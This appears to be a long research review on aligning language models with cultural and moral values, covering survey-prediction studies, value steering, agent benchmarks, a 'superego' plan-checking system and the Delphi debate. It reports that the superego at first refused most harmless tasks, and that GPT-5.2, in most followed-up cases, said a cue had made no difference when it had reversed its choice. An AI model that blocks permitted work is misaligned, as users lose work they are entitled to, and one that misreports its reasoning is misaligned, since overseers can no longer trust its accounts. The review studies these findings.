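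Average accuracy can also hide differences between demographic groups. One version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 63.7%, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much between groups. Training Llama 3.1 8B on answers from around the world raised its accuracy most in the regions where it had been lowest, with a gain of 18 points for South Americans compared with 12.5 for people in Oceania.

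#### Predicting choices in dilemmas

Survey answers are easier to predict than choices. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) describes UniMoral, a dataset of choices in 488 dilemmas. In one, a police officer has orders to arrest his cousin but finds the evidence weak. The dilemmas came from Reddit posts and classic psychology tests, and a language model rewrote or extended them. Three people judged each dilemma in each of the dataset's six languages, giving 8,784 judgements.

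The participants also filled in questionnaires on moral foundations and Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and wrote short descriptions of themselves. Kumar and Jurgens had three small models predict a person's choice from one kind of information at a time. The person's moral values worked best, followed closely by the self-description. Both predicted choices better than the cultural scores or examples of the person's past decisions.

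However, the predictions were not significantly better than chance, so this ranking is weak evidence that moral values are the most useful information to put in a prompt. The ranking also changed when the models had to identify the ethical principle behind a choice, such as following rules or doing good for the majority. In that task, examples from the same person helped most and were the only information that made predictions clearly better than chance.

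The three models each had at most about eight billion parameters, and a leading model of 2026 might do better. But people's choices may just be hard to predict from general values, as they were in Yao and colleagues' study.

### Preferences for a model's replies

People also disagree about how a model should answer them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each. The survey used 60 everyday requests, with replies chosen to express different values, mostly from the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For a request about redecorating a living room, for example, one reply emphasised personal style (self-expression) and another durability (survival). Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked their favourite of four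 replies to each: one from each end of an axis, a balanced one, and the default reply of a Llama model.

In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle of the map, but a substantial share fell clearly in each of its four quarters. Chance probably explains some of this spread. Only about 14 of the requests each person saw concerned these two axes, so someone who picked replies at random could easily have landed away from the middle. A person may also want a durable sofa for reasons that have little to do with their values.

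The models varied far less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 leading models, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to label the values expressed in the replies. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quarter that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

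This uniformity makes it harder to build a value dataset from people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, the ratings can't show this difference. In the tests, between 60% and 80% of sets of four replies contained no traditional reply, and a similar share contained no survival reply. Similarly, if all four replies tell the frail parent's child to do what feels right, a rater who thinks that the child must stay can't choose a reply that matches their view.

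The remedy is to generate the replies together and tell the model to make them differ in their values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It produced more replies of all four kinds, and standard training methods then learned people's differing preferences significantly better. Replies generated this way by one model worked better than ordinary replies from all 21 models. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries. More than a quarter of the judgements include the rater's explanation, which could help a model learn why people disagree.

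The method finds only the differences that researchers think to ask for. If they ask for traditional and secular replies, they will learn how people divide on tradition, but they could miss a local disagreement over whether a daughter owes her parents more than a son does.

### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a culture

Most of the tests described so far treat a country as a culture, mainly because surveys sample people by country. A national sample usually includes too few members of a small minority to measure their views precisely. If a survey reaches 1,200 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population will contribute about 24 of them. An estimate of the share of that group who agree with a statement could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

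Religion divides people within countries too. Religious people generally have stricter views about family and sexuality than non-religious people in the same country, and one country can have several religions. The prompt "Nigeria" covers large numbers of both Muslims and Christians.

Country labels fit migrants even less well. A woman in Berlin whose parents came from Turkey may have learned one set of expectations at home and another at school, and neither "Germany" nor "Turkey" describes her well. The person with the job offer would soon be in a similar position, living among new colleagues while relatives at home still judged the decision to leave. Users would have to specify in the prompt whose expectations they care about.

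Countries' values also change, and not always in the same direction. The share of Australians who chose obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% when the World Values Survey first asked them to 18% in the latest wave, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. A model that learned mainly from older text would make the two countries look much more alike than they are now. The biggest changes have been in attitudes such as tolerance of divorce and homosexuality, so old data is most misleading on some of the subjects where countries differ most.

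Country is still a better guide to a person's values than age or sex. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) scored survey respondents from eight countries by how traditional or secular their answers were, and the scores differed much more between countries than between age groups or sexes. Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures did, but they studied only four Asian countries, which may have more in common than Japan and Nigeria do. Some of the groups were also small, so they may have differed partly by chance.

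Benkler and colleagues also had an OpenAI model from 2022 play people of various ages, sexes and nationalities. It portrayed older people as more traditional, but the older survey respondents were slightly more secular. The model may have been less wrong than this suggests. Secular countries such as Japan have many old people and religious countries such as Nigeria have many young ones, so older people could be more secular overall even if they are more traditional within each country.

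The model captured differences between groups of people much better in some countries than in others. Its answers explained about 80% of the variation between age and sex groups in the United States, but only 1% in Nigeria. Newer models have probably improved, but this result is a reason to be cautious about detailed profiles. Adding "aged 60" to a prompt helps only if the model has learned how the views of 60-year-olds in that country differ from those of other people there.

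Broader labels such as "Western" and "Eastern" can also mislead. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Americans accepted the sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese people, but the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones. Earlier studies that compared only these countries therefore probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

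### What societies share

The same study is also some of the best evidence for a moral pattern that holds across societies. Awad and colleagues collected 70,000 people's responses to three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers:

- **Switch:** someone can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker.
- **Loop:** someone can divert the trolley to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five.
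- **Footbridge:** someone can push a large man in front of the trolley, which will kill him and stop it.

On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) notes that another study, covering 45 countries, had broadly consistent results.

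Acceptance varied a lot, though, especially in Footbridge. It tended to be higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friendships are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy, such as support for sacrificing someone. Correlations between countries can't establish that this is the cause.

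A model could therefore rank the three cases correctly for any of these countries without information about which one it was, but it would need that information to predict whether most people there would accept a particular sacrifice.

The participants were volunteers who had found a popular website, and about a third were college-educated young men. Such people may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are, which would make the pattern look more universal than it is. But this sample can't easily explain why the order was the same in every country.

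The website was the Moral Machine, which the researchers had built to study self-driving cars. In its main experiment, visitors chose whom a car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old.

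The countries formed three clusters, which the researchers called western, eastern and southern. People in the southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing the young than people in the eastern one. The differences between countries were related to their institutions and to long-standing cultural traits. The researchers also compared the nearly 492,000 people who gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found no marked differences along these lines. This again suggests that a person's country is a more useful label than their demographic details, at least for these dilemmas. The result may not apply to family life, where age and gender often determine who is expected to provide care.

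#### Shared values and shared forms of cooperation

Studies of general values also find a lot of agreement. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest of which covered about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as very important. Only conformity values showed a pattern that would make them good candidates for measuring a culture's shared outlook.

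In the case of the job abroad, the wish for independence and the bond with a parent are widely shared values, so a cultural prompt doesn't need to show that either matters. How far a child should conform to the family's expectations is more likely to depend on the culture, so a cue about conformity would probably help the model more than another example of affection between parents and children.

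Purity is another promising subject for cues. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes a study that gave 3,902 people in 19 countries a questionnaire on moral foundations. Purity was the foundation most strongly related to cultural differences, and people in less Western, educated and rich societies valued it more. This fits the high between-country shares for religion and sexuality in the World Values Survey. It also means that a model could identify a culture from cues about purity and still have little information about how people there treat frail parents.

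Morality as cooperation is the theory that moral rules help people work together. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. People almost always considered these behaviours good, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

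Unlike an online experiment, this evidence includes small societies whose members would never have visited the Moral Machine. But it is easier to learn that a society praises helping relatives than to learn how much its members would give up to do so. Awad and colleagues make a similar point about other supposed universals. Every culture forbids some kinds of killing, for instance, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation. Most people also judge accidental harm less harshly than intentional harm, yet the distinction almost disappears in some small societies.

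Shared values help the proposal's second step because they give a model principles it can apply almost anywhere, even in a society with little presence in its training data. IndieValueCatalog provides some hint of this. When Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model on answers from each continent, the European model was the best of these at predicting Africans' answers, and the North American model was the best at predicting South Americans'. On every continent, a model trained on answers from the whole world did at least as well as the continental models. The way one value predicts another therefore seems to be partly the same across continents.

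Values shared across cultures also make some cultural cues nearly uninformative, such as neighbours' admiration for a son who nursed his sick mother. A user would give the model more information by describing how people reacted when two shared values conflicted. For example, the user could report what people said about a daughter who turned down a good job to stay at home, or about one who took the job and visited twice a year.

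## From stated values to a choice of action

Suppose a model answers the World Values Survey as most Egyptians would, and strongly agrees that adult children must provide long-term care for their parents. A user in Cairo asks it whether to take a job abroad. The model could recommend going without contradicting its survey answer, because the advice also depends on facts about the family and on what would happen to the parent. It could also recommend going because it gives ambition more weight than most Egyptians would. The user would have trouble telling from the advice alone which of these reasons led to it.

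A survey answer helps only with ranking the values in conflict, and it helps only a little. Some gap between stated values and actions is therefore reasonable, and researchers have to work out how much of that gap is a fault.

### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between stated values and chosen actions with a dataset called ValAct-15K. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice on work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, and the team arranged these actions into five multiple-choice questions with four options each. Ten models from 2024 and 2025, five American and five Chinese, answered the questions and completed a 40-item values questionnaire. The researchers also recruited 55 people in the United States,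 who each answered about 107 of the questions, and kept the answers of the 47 who passed attention checks.

The team then compared each value's strength in the questionnaire with its strength in the choices. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so stated values predicted choices poorly for both. Each comparison involves only ten values, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

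The models made very similar choices overall, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation among people is noise, because each person saw a given value in only about 43 questions, and people repeated their own answer to a duplicated question just 69% of the time. Two models could also disagree about many situations and still correlate this highly, because they could choose benevolent actions equally often in total but in different situations.

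The options may have produced some of the agreement. In the dataset's published example, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting the mother. The mother could propose a meeting to revisit their agreement about new partners, or remind him of "the family traditions and values you both agreed to uphold". Few people would pick the second option, however much they care about tradition. If many options are this awkward, models and people will avoid the same ones whatever their values. That would help explain why people's average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models'.

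Huang and colleagues then assigned values to four of the models. When told to pick the action that best fitted a value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value strongly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The researchers call this role-play resistance, but the drop may instead reflect how people behave, since even someone devoted to achievement doesn't always take the most ambitious option.

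#### Values and advice in the same situation

A general questionnaire and a particular dilemma are so different that they were bound to disagree somewhat. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, made a closer comparison. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model first rated whether its advice should encourage each of Schwartz's values, discourage it or stay neutral. The model then wrote the advice, either straight away or after reasoning in four steps, and a separate system based on GPT-4.1 judged which values the advice supported. The table gives the match between ratings and advice on 500 of the requests, where 1 would be perfect and random labels would score about 0.30:

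| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning lowered the match in every model except Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four. GPT-4o often included achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. In the example of the job abroad, such a model might include the child's career in its reasoning but only the parent's safety in its advice.

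The scoring exaggerates the gap, because it treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral. A model that endorses seven values and writes a short, sensible reply about three of them will score badly. But the advice left out some kinds of value more than others, which brevity alone doesn't explain. When Rakshit and colleagues had other models check for such mismatches, rewriting the finished advice helped more than correcting the reasoning.

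### Training on survey answers

If survey answers predict choices so loosely, training a model on them might change only its survey answers. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small models in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's values and had each model rate its agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each value, using the model's own ratings as training data but changing the rating of every statement about that value to 1.

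The copies rated new statements about the chosen value 2.3 to 2.6 points lower on average, and their ratings for the other values changed by less than 0.6. To check whether anything else had changed, the researchers had the models judge posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict to expect from someone who cares less about that value. In one example, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives security less weight should be more likely to blame them.

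The table shows how far each copy moved towards the expected verdicts. Negative scores mean that it moved away from them:

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
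| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

The score counts probability twice if it moves from one verdict to the opposite one, so Qwen's average of 18.5% could mean that only about nine percentage points of probability moved. Survey answers still clearly affected judgements of a quite different kind. Two other training and steering methods that used the same statements had little useful effect.

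Conformity failed in all three models, which is a difficulty for the proposal because conformity includes meeting a family's expectations. Nie and colleagues noticed that their conformity statements were mostly about following, obeying and respecting, while their statements for other values more often described actions. When they rewrote the conformity statements as actions, all three scores became positive, at 2.0% to 3.6%. When they rewrote the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism to be more passive, those scores fell. A survey item about a duty may therefore teach a model less about how to act than an item about what dutiful people do.

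The effect also extended to some decisions in text-based games. Copies that rated achievement lower scored fewer points and committed fewer ethical violations, though lowering the rating for power had no consistent effect. Raising a value worked much less well than lowering it, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly. A developer who wanted a model to care more about family duty would need to raise a value, which is the harder change to make.

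### Telling a model which value comes first

Telling the model how to rank the values would be much easier. Chiu and colleagues tried this with DailyDilemmas, a set of dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote from short descriptions of everyday acts. They used system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. For each principle that OpenAI had published for its models, they instructed GPT-4 Turbo in one prompt to favour the values that support the principle, and in another to favour those that oppose it.

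The prompts generally didn't work. For example, both privacy prompts made the model favour privacy more. Chiu and colleagues concluded that users cannot effectively steer a model's priorities with system prompts, but they tested only one model, and some of the principles matched very few dilemmas. Before steering, the model's weighted totals for the two sides of the privacy question were just 6.0 and 7.5.

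Newer models are easier to influence. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, on 358 of the dilemmas. They added short cues in favour of one value, such as a remark that the user would prefer the option that prioritises courage. The cues moved the models' choices by 12.3 percentage points on average. Models that had originally chosen against the named value usually kept their choice, but a cue changed it 24.7% of the time, or 28.9% when the value was loyalty.

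Most of those cues were in the user's message, so they don't directly contradict the older result about system prompts. Other studies come closer to contradicting it. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a system prompt that emphasised empathy and understanding made all the models use that value 20–40% more. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini chose justice over autonomy about 70% of the time by default, but could reverse its priorities when given a priority order to follow, though less well in Hindi than in the other languages tested. In one comparison, telling it to put honesty above justice reduced how often it did so from 64.5% to 61.8%.

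#### When a cue backfires

A cultural prompt often reports what people in a community prefer, and this may make a strong model less likely to choose what they prefer. In a small pilot by Blandfort and colleagues, GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, had to choose which of two areas to evacuate first during a wildfire. It chose a public housing zone over a wealthy district 86% of the time. When the prompt said that people in a survey had preferred to save the public housing residents, this fell to 67%.

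This kind of reversal was common in the study's life-and-death choices between social groups, where it made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects. It almost never happened in DailyDilemmas, so advice about a parent is probably safer. When models explained their reasoning in such cases, they often objected to the cue as unfair or discriminatory. That may be a good reason to resist the cue, but users might not learn that the reversal happened, because in 78% of the reversals the researchers followed up, the model identified the cue and said it had made no difference.

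When models reasoned, examples had more influence on their choices between groups, because the models treated them as evidence of a hidden rule. The proposal relies on this ability to infer a rule from examples, but in the experiment it led DeepSeek to conclude from a few examples that the task was to put rich people first.

### Values in agents

Choosing an option is still easier than carrying it out. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task, often over many steps. An agent helping with the job abroad might search for carers, write to the sister and draft a letter to the employer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about a described scenario are unlikely to represent what an agent built on that model would do. The agent receives different inputs, can take different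 actions and has to respond to their results.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task brings two values into conflict without naming them, and another model scores the agent's steps for signs of each value. When the researchers gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats.

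The 14 models tested were fairly similar as agents. On a scale of everyday values, family loyalty ranked first or second in ten models, and privacy ranked last or second to last in all 14. An agent with these priorities might work hard to find care for the parent but share the parent's medical details with more people than it should.

The software around the model also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked conformity seventh of Schwartz's ten values in a simple set-up, but second in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. The same program could shift two models in opposite directions, so a developer can't measure its effect on one model and apply the same correction to others.

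Dong and colleagues also told three models to follow a new order of five moral foundations, chosen to be as different as possible from each model's usual order. When given the order in a prompt, the models put an average of 1.3 foundations in the right place, compared with one for a random order. When given it in a skill file, a set of written instructions that the agent software loads, they put 3.7 in the right place. The skill-file figure uses the best of three programs for each model, so it somewhat overstates the advantage, but the advantage is large. With a skill file, GPT-5.4 reproduced the whole order.

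### The superego system

Nell Watson's later work also relies on written instructions. EthicsNet was meant to teach machines good behaviour from examples, but the "superego" that Watson and colleagues built in 2025 checks an agent's plans against rules the user has chosen.

Users pick one or more "Creed Constitutions", such as rules for vegans or for people who keep Jewish dietary law, and set each to a level from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). Before the agent acts, a second model checks its plan against the rules. It can allow the plan, block it, suggest an alternative or ask the user. A set of universal rules against serious harm always applies. Level 5 lets users set a ban that no benefit can outweigh, which a weighted sum of values handles badly.

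In tests, the system sharply reduced harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 9.1% of a set of manipulative prompts on its own and to 2.1% with the superego. The superego also raised the model's refusal rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, from 52.6% to 99.4%.

At first the superego also blocked far too much. The system refused about 75% of harmless tasks with Gemini as the agent and 52% with Claude Sonnet 4. Watson and colleagues then clarified the superego's instructions, for example by telling it to assume that people are allowed to use their own accounts. With Claude, the revised system refused 2.3% of harmless tasks, the same as without the superego, and 96.6% of harmful tasks, up from 72.0% without it. The team wrote no rules for particular test items but revised and tested the system on the same benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere.

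All these tests used only the universal rules, so they provide no evidence about how well the system follows a community's norms. In an informal trial, the team loaded 28 constitutions for an agent planning a picnic. The agent used only a few of them, and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that didn't exist.

The superego also made factual mistakes, and its rules could not help if it misunderstood what the agent was about to do. In one test, a user asked an agent to search a doctor's emails for requests for illegitimate prescriptions and to confirm by email any that had been paid for. The superego approved this as fraud prevention, possibly because it didn't know that the agent could send emails.

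### Written rules and a few cues

Suppose the user's family writes down a rule that a child may work abroad if someone reliable looks after the parent and the child pays a fair share of the cost. The rule settles whether paying for care counts as doing one's duty, which the neighbours' judgements left open. The family can read and change the rule, and a program can compare it with an agent's plan. If the model had instead inferred the family's values from cues, nobody would know what it had inferred until it gave bad advice.

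But somebody has to write the rule, and a grandfather and his 25-year-old granddaughter would probably write different ones. Each might describe what people should say rather than what they do. Written rules also leave out whatever the writer didn't think of, such as a father who wants his child at home so he can control them. Cues can capture some of this unspoken knowledge, because people who have never stated a rule about emigrants can still say which emigrants they admire.

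The two methods can work together. A model could read the cues, write out the rules they seem to imply, and let the user correct them before it gives advice. When Wang and colleagues tested small reasoning models on survey questions, norms the models derived from examples helped more than the raw examples did. Nobody corrected the norms in that test, but a user could point out that "children must stay with their parents" should be "children must make sure that their parents have care".

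### Cars and hospitals

The 2022 forum objection was that systems in cars and hospitals have no English-language interface. This no longer holds where software offers functions that a language model can call. The environments in *Agent-ValueBench* offer functions to look up, add, change and delete records. Much of a hospital's information is already in words, and a model can read a referral letter and suggest which patient to see first. Values can also affect physical behaviour, at least in simulation. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes embodied agents that started in the same state but acted differently depending on how they weighted different values, with some putting leisure first.

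However, a connection doesn't make the decisions good. In another pilot by Blandfort and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose which group of patients to treat first after a disaster. It chose those arriving by private ambulance from a well-off area 53% of the time. When the prompt said that the head of emergency medicine preferred to treat this group first, this dropped to 12%. The model may have been right to resist favouring richer patients, but a hospital could not safely rely on a model that responds so unpredictably to instructions. The hospital would need to test the model on its own cases. This partly supports the other half of the forum objection, that these situations are too specific for a general model.

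The objection is stronger for cars. A car may have only a fraction of a second to brake, which is too little time for a language model to reason about values. The car's controls also depend on distances and speeds. A model could still help in advance, for instance by suggesting how much time and space a car should give people who cross slowly. Engineers would then have to turn the suggestion into numbers, such as a waiting time and a minimum distance, and test the car as they would after any other change.

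## Whether a culturally expected action is an ethical one

A model may correctly predict that people in a village expect a child to stay with a frail parent, but advising the child to stay also requires the premise that staying is ethical.

Written out as an argument, the advice looks like this:

1. People in this community judge that the child should stay.
2. The child should do what people in this community judge right.
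3. Therefore, the child should stay.

The value dataset and the cultural prompt provide evidence that an action is culturally expected, but not that it is ethical. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how.

Training the model on works of ethics would not supply the second statement, even though these works are full of claims about what people ought to do. Luca Rivelli explains why in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, a paper from IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). In training, "lying is wrong" is only a fact about what somebody wrote. Other writers disagree, and in Rivelli's view a model that learns statistical patterns cannot tell which of them is correct.

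Facts about a community can still matter a great deal. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that ethical principles need their own justification, but that applying them always involves facts. For example, under one possible principle, a child may leave a parent only if the parent will be safe and won't be humiliated. It then matters whether the neighbours would shun a father whose child had left, and a model that predicts local opinion could help answer that. The prediction is useful even to someone who rejects the second statement.

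### Where the missing premise could come from

#### Relativism

Moral relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only relative to the standards of some society or group. If this is true, and the village is the relevant group, correctly predicting the village's judgement also gives the correct moral answer. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared morality to motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground, and there is no further fact about whether the passenger is *really* moving. Relativism also explains why some moral disagreements persist between people who agree on all the facts.

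This is a plausible account of the job abroad. Parents in Cairo may have planned their old age around living with a child, and parents in Amsterdam around a pension and a care home, so leaving could be wrong in Cairo and fine in Amsterdam. But someone who rejects relativism can accept this too, because a universal principle like "don't abandon people who have relied on you" would also give different results in the two cities.

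Relativism is least plausible when applied to moral reformers. If an act is right whenever a society accepts it, the first people to condemn slavery in a slave-owning society were mistaken, and the society didn't improve when it came to agree with them. *Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) describes the "ethical compass" that many theories attribute to people, which lets them break with a harmful culture. Developers train language models on cultural material and on people's feedback, without explicitly modelling anything like this compass. A model that only predicted local opinion would label reformers' views wrong until their society accepted them.

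Some relativists, such as David Wong, reply that a morality has to serve certain functions, like helping people cooperate, and that several moralities can do so, but not every morality can. This requirement rules out some of the cruellest norms, but a survey of what people believe can't show which norms meet it.

#### The authority of the majority

The best argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 proof that if people judge a question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

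By the same arithmetic, if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 people is right about 2% of the time. People who grew up with the same prejudice don't judge independently, so polling more of them adds little. Condorcet's result also assumes there is a right answer for the majority to find, which a relativist would deny.

Another argument is that, in fairness, people who have to live under a shared rule should each have an equal say in it. This is a good reason to obey a tax law that you voted against, but it doesn't make the law right. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) likewise distinguish the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. The argument also doesn't apply to the decision to take a job abroad, because that isn't a shared rule and the neighbours didn't vote on it.

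#### Reflection and expertise

Perhaps the child should do what people would approve of after careful thought, rather than what they approve of now. Philosophers often use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which someone compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and adjusts both until they agree. The method is attractive because it removes judgements that people would themselves reject, such as those made in haste or based on false information, without imposing anyone else's values on them.

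However, people who start from different judgements may reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions, and reflection may make a bigot's views more consistent without making them less bigoted. Appealing to experts doesn't solve this, because moral philosophers disagree about the main theories, and researchers tend to recruit their panels from a few countries, as MoReBench did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies a similar idea to everyone. It defines the goal for AI as what humanity would want if people were more rational, knowledgeable and united. Kazeev and Phan object that somebody would first have to work out what that is. A dataset of present opinions doesn't show what people would want under those conditions.

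#### Realism

Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. As LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) explain in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics*, a realist takes "murder is wrong" to be true or false whatever the local conventions are. On this view, human judgements are fallible evidence about moral facts. A whole society can therefore be wrong, but when societies that have had little contact condemn the same act, their agreement is some evidence that the act is wrong.

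But it is hard to correct unreliable moral judgements without a more reliable standard to check them against. A developer would have to decide which judgements to discount, and that already takes moral judgement. Many philosophers also reject moral realism. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes and so can't be true or false, while error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts.

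A correct prediction of what a culture expects would settle what the child should do only if we assume relativism or the authority of the majority. These two premises give the worst results when most people are prejudiced. Reflection and realism allow for a mistaken majority, but then something other than the dataset has to correct the mistakes.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi predicts American crowdworkers' moral judgements with about 93% accuracy, and it became the main target for critics of this kind of system. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) examines the version that went online in 2021. It quotes the scholar Mike Ananny's view that ethical inquiry is a social and cultural achievement, not "a test to be passed".

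Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging people's moral judgements. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the real weight. That worked because someone could weigh the ox. Moral judgements can't be checked against a measurement, so a model that learns the average judgement learns only what a certain group thought at a certain time. Averages also tend to favour the status quo. Talat and colleagues point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and that people in earlier centuries defended slavery.

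Societies gave up such views partly because people argued about them. With Delphi, there is nobody to argue with, a result Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy". The crowdworkers could defend their own judgements, but they don't know what the model does with them, and the model can't take responsibility for anything.

They also reject the Delphi team's claim that the model is purely descriptive. When someone asks whether an act is acceptable, the answer "it's wrong" is a moral verdict. Some of Delphi's verdicts weren't about morality, though. It gave the answer "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon drinking coffee, presumably because of a religious rule, and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, presumably because of her health.

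#### Rawls and the case for many simple judgements

In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from examples. The first is that abstract rules are hard for machines to apply to real situations, especially when the rules conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt people you love" often do. The second is that learning from many people's views on simple cases reduces the influence of the researchers' own values.

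The 1951 procedure that the team cite is by Rawls, who wanted competent judges who were informed, reasonable and sympathetic. He used only their considered judgements, made after careful inquiry and with nothing to gain. Paid workers responding quickly to one-line descriptions meet these conditions rather loosely.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd's prejudices will end up in the model. They note that Rawls later revised his method so that principles of justice could correct popular judgements as well as be corrected by them. They tried two ways of adding such principles as constraints.

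For Delphi+, the Delphi team collected new judgements on about 78,000 queries from users of the public demo, many about race, gender and other social identities. Delphi+ rejected 0.7% of the statements in the team's human-rights test, compared with 1.3% for Delphi.

The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, judges them using both Delphi and the rules, and looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, while the hybrid rated it as negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative queries and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

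These improvements achieve only half of what Rawls had in mind. The hybrid can set aside a rule in a particular case, but it doesn't revise the rule. Adding the constraints also loses part of the original advantage, because researchers had to choose which rules to add and which topics needed more data.

#### What they still disagree about

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi reflects a narrow group of Americans, that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in its dataset, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. But they treat prejudice as an error that better data and rules can reduce. Talat and colleagues argue that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy" because its verdict replaces a debate that people should have with one another.

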